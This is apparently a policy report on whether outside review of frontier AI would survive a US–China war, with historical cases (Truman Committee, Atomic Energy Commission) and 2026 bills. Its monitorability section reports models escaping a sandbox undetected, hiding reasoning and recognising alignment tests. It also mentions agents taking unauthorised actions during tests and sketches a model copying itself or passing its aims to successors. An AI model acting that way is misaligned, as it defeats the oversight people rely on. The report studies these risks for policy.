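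Outsiders are more likely to miss a fault if they have little access. METR's October review of another part of the August report drew only on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A reviewer who relies only on the developer's report can catch bad reasoning, but not a fault that the developer never recorded.

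### Can testers trust a model that suspects a test?

Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that this was getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

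The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

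Researchers also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched for escapes but could see only the model's actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all its runs. The results come from the weakest sandbox, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. Because the models were told to escape, the test measures their ability to do so rather than whether they would choose to.

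Models also recognise tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models.

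If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, testers learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Bad behaviour in the same test is more informative, although a model that believes the whole situation is fake may act worse than it would with real people.

Adding testers helps only if they work differently. Suppose three teams each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a fault. If their results are independent, at least one will expose it 78 percent of the time. But if the model recognises all three tests by the same clue, such as unrealistic email addresses, the chance stays at 40 percent.

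Evidence from records of a model's real work depends less on making the model believe a test is real. These records show what the model did during training, inside the company or in an accident, and METR and Redwood Research used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They are also becoming more important because risks now emerge earlier, during development, as UK AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Outside testing is therefore becoming less reliable when it consists of standard tests on a finished model, but more valuable when outsiders can read the records. A government at war would probably classify the records first, which could leave outsiders with only the standard tests.

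Testing can itself be dangerous. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people during its hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which allowed most of the work to resume by October. Every additional organisation that runs a dangerous model needs similar precautions, which is a fair argument for keeping the number of such organisations small.

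### From an unnoticed fault to permanent damage

Developers and armed forces already give models a good deal of power. Central Command used Claude to suggest targets in Iran, and developers use their models to help build the next ones. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

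An outside warning reduces a model's power only if someone acts on it, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In a war against a rival AI power, the same officials might fear losing the model more than the fault they were warned about. Even without testers, engineers could limit what every model is allowed to do. A model that can recommend a strike but not launch one is less dangerous if it is misaligned, provided people really check its recommendations.

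The evidence for permanent damage is the weakest, because nothing of the kind has happened. People stopped the AI agents in both the Hugging Face attack and the UK AISI incident. In theory, a model could copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. It could also pass its aims to the models it helps to train, so that switching it off would leave a faulty successor in place. Developers could prevent the second outcome by keeping older versions they trust and reverting to them if needed, but that would be a hard decision in the middle of a war.

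Slow review also becomes less useful as progress speeds up. METR gave its judgement of Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later. At twice the old pace, that delay would allow what used to be more than seven months of progress, and a fault could have spread to newer models by the time the judgement arrived.

### The case for one well-guarded project

Someone can accept all of this and still want the government to merge the leading developers into a single secret project, because competition between companies gets in the way of review. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence could help other developers go faster. A single project would have no domestic rivals to hide such evidence from, so its reviewers could read everything. It could also spend a month on a test without falling behind another American company. Government specialists could test a model against classified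 knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, which no company's staff could do.

A single project under military guard might also prevent theft, because it would give thieves fewer places to attack than several companies with thousands of employees, contractors and guests. Thieves can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and no outside evaluator could help after that.

Supporters can add that the public would lose less than it seems, because information about AI risks already comes mainly from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Closed review also worked when the Manhattan Project's physicists correctly concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. However, nobody has a similar calculation for whether a model is misaligned.

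The number of projects may matter more than whether outsiders review them. Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault, and outside review catches half of such faults. If four companies each build a model, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one faulty model gets through is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.096). A single project with no outside review is safer, with a risk of 5 percent. But all four companies train their models in similar ways. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their combined risk is close to 2.5 percent, about half that of the single project.

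*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), from the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest analysis of merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger could improve security and might reduce racing between Western developers. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain. If it made the United States faster, a bigger lead could reduce the pressure to race, or China could respond by speeding up. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also make the project slower.

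Forethought considers it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. If one project has the country's only powerful AI, no one else in the country can match the power of whoever directs that project. A president could use such AI to replace officials who might have refused an illegal order. This could end badly even without misalignment, because the AI could be doing exactly what it was told.

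One reply in favour of merging is that every extra project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned AI, so a slow, bureaucratic project would be welcome. Against merging, the government could perhaps protect several companies to a high standard while keeping them separate. A single project might also employ as many people as the companies did, and so have as many potential spies.

Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on good versions of either a single project or several. This is sensible because merging the companies and shutting out reviewers are separate decisions. In the example above, a single project that kept its outside reviewers would have a risk of only 2.5 percent, even if companies' faults were independent.

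Forethought has since explored joint development by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). In such a project, each country's inspectors would be independent of the other governments. But a war between the United States and China would rule out a project that included both, leaving at most a project among allies.

### The danger of losing to a less careful power

A third view is that defeat would be worse than anything review could prevent. If the enemy builds the decisive AI first and takes less care, American testing will not have protected anyone.

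This view can be right, but only for certain probabilities. Suppose a country has an 80 percent chance of building the AI first. Its AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without outside review and 8 percent with it, while the enemy's carries 20 percent. Without review, the total risk is 12 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20). Review lowers the total unless the delay it causes cuts the chance of winning by more than 13 percentage points. Defeat is also bad in itself. If people consider an enemy victory as bad as a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, review is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of winning by less than about 4 points.

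When AI speeds up research, the argument for avoiding delays gets stronger. If AI has doubled the pace, a three-month delay loses six months of progress at the old pace. But relying on AI for research also gives a misaligned model more influence over its successors, which makes it more valuable to find the fault early. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the testing has to happen before the next model can start training.

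There is little evidence about whether the enemy would be less careful. China's compulsory tests mostly concern content and don't cover secret military systems, while the United States has no federal testing requirement. Each country could see the other as the reckless one and would then have a reason to drop its own tests.

### Where the three views disagree

People who want outside scrutiny, a single project or speed may all fear the same catastrophe. They disagree about several facts:

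| Question | Answer that favours outside scrutiny | Answer that favours one secret project | Answer that favours speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders find dangerous faults that insiders miss? | Often | Rarely, if insiders can read everything | Too rarely to justify waiting |
| Do rival companies' models have the same faults? | Yes, so extra companies add little risk | No, so every company adds risk | Matters less than who wins |
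| How would an enemy get a dangerous model? | By building one, so secrecy at home gains little | By stealing one | By building one first |
| How much would a few months' delay matter? | Little | Little, once domestic rivals are gone | It could decide the war |

The fear of concentrated power is harder to put in the table, because it depends on who would be in charge and what could stop them.

Researchers could test in peacetime whether outside reviewers find faults that a developer's own staff miss. The developer could train a hidden fault into some of its models, then give the models to its staff and to an outside team without saying which were faulty. If the outsiders found no faults that the staff had missed, the case for a closed project would be stronger. If they found many, officials could weigh the number of missed faults against the weeks that outside review takes. Planted faults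 may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that either team could find those too.

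## Which checks have survived wars, and what would do the same for AI?

At the height of the Second World War, a US Senate committee investigating war production exposed dangerous faults that insiders had missed or hidden. The committee ran from 1941 until 1948 and held 432 public hearings.

### The Truman Committee

In early 1941 Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, toured army camps under construction and saw contractors wasting money. He proposed an investigation, and the Senate created a committee under him on 1 March, nine months before the United States entered the war. It started with seven members and a budget of $15,000.

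Truman had read about a Civil War committee that interfered with generals, so he kept his own committee away from strategy. It looked at contracts, costs and the quality of what factories delivered. Within days of Pearl Harbor, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson urged President Roosevelt to have the committee suspended because answering its questions took up officials' time, but Roosevelt left it alone.

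In 1943 the committee investigated a Wright Aeronautical factory at Lockland, Ohio, that made engines for bombers such as the B-25. It reported in July that the company had delivered defective engines and falsified tests and inspection records to get the army to accept them. The army had its own inspectors in the factory, but some of their superiors were helping the company. The army's technical adviser, Charles Bond, later testified that company officials had wined and dined him, once on the night before he dismissed four inspectors whom a colleague considered troublemakers. In 1944 a court martial convicted three army officers of neglect of duty. No one knows how many crashes, if any, the engines caused.

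The army's inspectors were not independent, because they answered to a command that wanted engines. The senators were no better than the inspectors at testing engines, but they gave people in the factory someone outside the army to report problems to.

The same committee gave up quickly on the atomic bomb. On 17 June 1943 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman about the committee's questions on Hanford, the plutonium site. Stimson said that it was part of an important secret development and that he was one of only two or three people in the world who knew all about it. Truman replied that this was all he needed to hear. In the spring of 1944 Truman tried again, asking to send one staff member to Hanford, and Stimson refused.

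Truman had no way to verify what Stimson told him, and neither man proposed giving a senator clearance to inspect the Manhattan Project. Doing so might not have made anyone safer, since Truman's committee mostly looked for waste and probably would not have asked about fallout. But Truman's deference shows how a check can survive a war and still miss the most dangerous wartime project.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

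In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and imposed harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the work to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five civilians confirmed by the Senate. The Act also created a joint committee of both houses and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", which gave legislators a right to the kind of information that Stimson had refused Truman.

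Safety review improved in some ways. In 1947 the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts with access to secret designs, led by the physicist Edward Teller. By 1950 it had a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

Under the Reactor Safeguard Committee's rule, a 40,000-kilowatt reactor needed an exclusion zone with a two-mile radius. The committee also objected to building a powerful test reactor near Chicago, and the Atomic Energy Commission built it in the Idaho desert instead.

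But the AEC still judged the safety of the bombs it built and the nuclear power it promoted. After the Korean War began, it wanted a test site closer than the Pacific, and President Truman approved one in Nevada in December 1950. The site was about 65 miles from Las Vegas. The Manhattan Project's chief medical officer had recommended 150 miles after Trinity, but the government overrode that advice because of the war, even with the weapons program under civilian control.

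The commission also hid unwelcome advice in peacetime. In 1956 its reactor advisers, successors to Teller's committee, wrote to it doubting that there was enough evidence to call a planned reactor near Detroit safe. The commission withheld their letter and approved construction. In 1957 Congress made the advisers' committee a legal requirement and ordered it to publish its reports on reactor licences. The reactor partly melted in 1966, but little radiation escaped. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

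Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list reasons for caution in applying lessons from the early nuclear period to AI. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. People had also seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, while the risk of an AI accident is harder to see and depends more on theory. Congress might therefore find it harder to agree on a civilian regulator for AI, even after a war.

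### Four features that might protect a check

A legislature that wants a check to last through a war could set it up by statute, give its reviewers security clearances, have it report to someone outside the war effort, and put an end date on any waiver. There are historical examples for and against each of these measures.

**A statute** can protect a check during a war, but it is not always sufficient or necessary. In the best example of one working, a judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination of soldiers in 2004, during the Iraq war, because a 1998 law allowed only the president to waive the need for their consent. A law also requires the Pentagon to have a weapons-testing office, but the defence secretary was still able to cut most of its staff in 2025. The Truman Committee rested only on a Senate resolution, yet it outlasted the war because the army had no power over its budget or its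 members.

Security clearance lets reviewers see a danger, but the same secrecy rules limit whom they can tell. Teller's committee could get a reactor moved because its members were allowed to read the plans, but Truman could not get a single investigator into Hanford. The Manhattan Project's medical staff had the access they needed to predict fallout at Trinity, yet the residents received no warning.

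Lockland supports having reviewers **report to someone outside the war effort**. The army's inspectors there answered to the army and failed, while the Senate's investigators succeeded. The FDA is a counterexample. Although it was a civilian agency, it granted both consent waivers that the defence department requested for the Gulf War. An outside body can agree with the military, or feel that it can't refuse it in a crisis.

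One check is **an end date**. The emergency use authorization for the anthrax vaccine lapsed after the vaccine had received ordinary approval. But an end date does little if renewal takes only a signature. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. If officials must produce new evidence to renew a waiver, someone at least has to check whether the reason for it still exists.

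These cases are too few to rank the features, and the anthrax and Gulf War cases came from wars far smaller than one between AI powers. The cases do suggest that clearances and outside reporting work better together. Truman had an outside audience but no access to the bomb project, and the project's own doctors had no one outside it to report to. The reactor advisers had both access and an outside audience after 1957, though only in peacetime.

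### What Congress was considering in December 2026

None of the AI bills described here was law by early December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that models would have to meet government safety standards and that the commerce secretary could block a dangerous one. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions no national security exemption.

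Testing before internal use matters in a war because a government could keep its best model secret and never release it. The Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, while the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. A war could begin and end in that time, and a company that released a model every six weeks would release 13.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside companies. The Act would instead rely on outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a national security exemption in their comparison of the bills.

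Compulsory approval is less vulnerable to understaffing than the voluntary reviews of 2026. Developers release their models without a voluntary review if officials leave it short of staff, but no new model can come out if the approval office lacks the staff to approve it, and companies will complain loudly. A government in a hurry would then have to approve models without proper tests or ask Congress for an exception. The protection is weaker for a model that a company delivers only to the armed forces, if the law does not count that as a release.

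An earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so many of its scientists already hold clearances. But like the old AEC, it also develops the technology it would test.

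### The FRONTIER Act and its exemptions

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan later revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of the bill would create a civilian regulator but still leave a large gap in wartime. A new under secretary of commerce would license verification organisations. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it continuous access to unredacted records. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

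According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension of a model expires after 45 days, and a final one expires after 90 days unless a new finding supports continuing it. These limits apply to stopping a model, not to skipping a review, so they mainly protect the developer. Officials who wanted a suspended model back in service during a war would only have to wait for the order to expire. Congress would receive a copy of each order, which would make it harder to let one lapse unnoticed.

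The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the California and Illinois laws do. A developer would still have to assess the danger that its model might help a terrorist make a weapon, but not the danger from an army's lawful use of it. Developers could also redact published reports for national security. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), assessment reports sent to the regulator would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

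The bill contains a less obvious wartime exception in its standard for an acceptable model. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 50,000 people would kill 500 on average, so an assessor who expects it to save 300 lives would have to fail it. If war breaks out and the assessor now expects it to save 2,000 soldiers, the same model passes, with no waiver to publish or expire. Weighing benefits is sensible, but a fixed upper limit on risk would be harder to loosen in wartime.

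The regulator would also have little independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, whereas the Senate had to confirm the AEC's members. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, although nearly everything else in the bill depends on that post.

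The White House was also asking for outside checks by then. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The deadline could put auditors in place much sooner than any bill, but the White House set it alone and could easily drop it.

### A reporting rule for the Pentagon's suppliers

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill covering companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the defence department. These companies would have to tell the department who can access their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted on their own. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be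 material, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

This check would probably last through a war because it serves the armed forces, who don't want a model that an enemy has copied or that ignores its operator. But the reports would go to the department that wants the model, and the defence secretary would write the detailed rules. The bill would help the armed forces learn of a fault without giving anyone outside them a way to act on it.

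### Review inside a classified system

Two other proposals assume that much of the work will be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests changes to Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The federation wants the defence department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government and already have staff with security clearances. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

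The federation argues that the centres have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements limit outside work and they don't rely on funding from AI developers. But they depend on the defence department, which sponsors all four centres that the federation names. The NSA sponsors one of them, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres could catch technical mistakes in a benchmark but might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the threshold too high. Agencies would still make the final decision, and the benchmarks would stay classified. Publishing the partner criteria would be easier.

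The other proposal is for the extreme case in which the government merges frontier development into one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether this should happen but proposes safety checks for such a project. Congress would give legal authority to a civilian-led board of technical experts. The technical team would have to present a safety case for the next step at four points: before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it wider permissions. The project could go ahead only if a large majority of the board agreed.

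Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. The person would then have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from higher up. Because a spy or saboteur could abuse this power, Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause, but points out that a review might take too long if a model was already escaping control.

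Staff could also take a dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could argue the case to keep them anonymous. This would be modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After Robert Wilson left Los Alamos for the Trinity test, such a panel could have pursued his complaint about an unsafe experiment.

The design has no wartime exception at its checkpoints. If the team cannot make a safety case, the project stops there, even if a rival is close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for much more advanced models and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. This stopping rule is the design's greatest strength in theory, but it is also the rule a wartime president would most want to remove. Because the board's power would come from Congress, the president could not abolish the board alone but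 might persuade Congress to do so.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would do the checking | National security exemption or waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | None known |
| MONITOR Act | Newly announced Senate bill | Independent organisations, with government approval before release | None known |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee; since revised | Licensed organisations that developers hire | Excludes lawful federal activity; allows redactions |
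| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Senate proposal | Defence department, using suppliers' reports | None known |
| Changes to Executive Order 14409 | Recommendation only | Federally funded research centres | Benchmarks stay classified |
| Centralized project | Published design only | Expert board with authority from Congress | None at the checkpoints |

Under any of these bills, the Pentagon's monthly board could still waive the department's own testing rules. Congress could prevent this by writing the tests into law. It could also require the board to report each waiver and give it an end date, as the president's June memorandum already requires for some contract exceptions.

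### Do cleared evaluators become dependent on the agency they check?

People who work inside a secret system for years may come to think like the people they check, because they share offices and friends with them and often hope for a job later. They also need a security clearance to keep working, and the government can take it away. In 1954 the AEC revoked the clearance of Oppenheimer, who had led its main group of scientific advisers. The official reasons were his past associations with communists and doubts about his character, but he had also made powerful enemies by opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

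Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a more troubling example, because it failed as a check without anyone having to punish it. It had a basis in law, a right to secret information and complete independence from the army. Yet it became one of the strongest supporters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and remained so until Congress abolished it in 1977. Its members owed their importance to their knowledge of atomic energy, and they gained influence as the programme grew.

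The simplest way to keep inspectors independent of the companies they inspect is to rotate them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American power plants but moves them after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to move sooner, though each new evaluator would need time to learn a company's systems.

A law can also penalise reviewers for staying silent about problems. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent of the AI industry. It would not have to examine their independence from the government, though a lack of that independence is the more likely problem in a war.

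Defenders of evaluators with security clearances can also argue that no others may be available during a war. An evaluator who reports only half the faults they find is still better than none, as long as officials don't trust a model more because it passed. But officials might trust it more, because even a careless approval, like the one for the Nimrod's safety case, can reassure people.

A second group of evaluators would make this less likely, especially if it reported to Congress and a different agency controlled its clearances. If the two groups disagreed, legislators would know there was something to ask about, whereas Truman had only Stimson's word in 1943.
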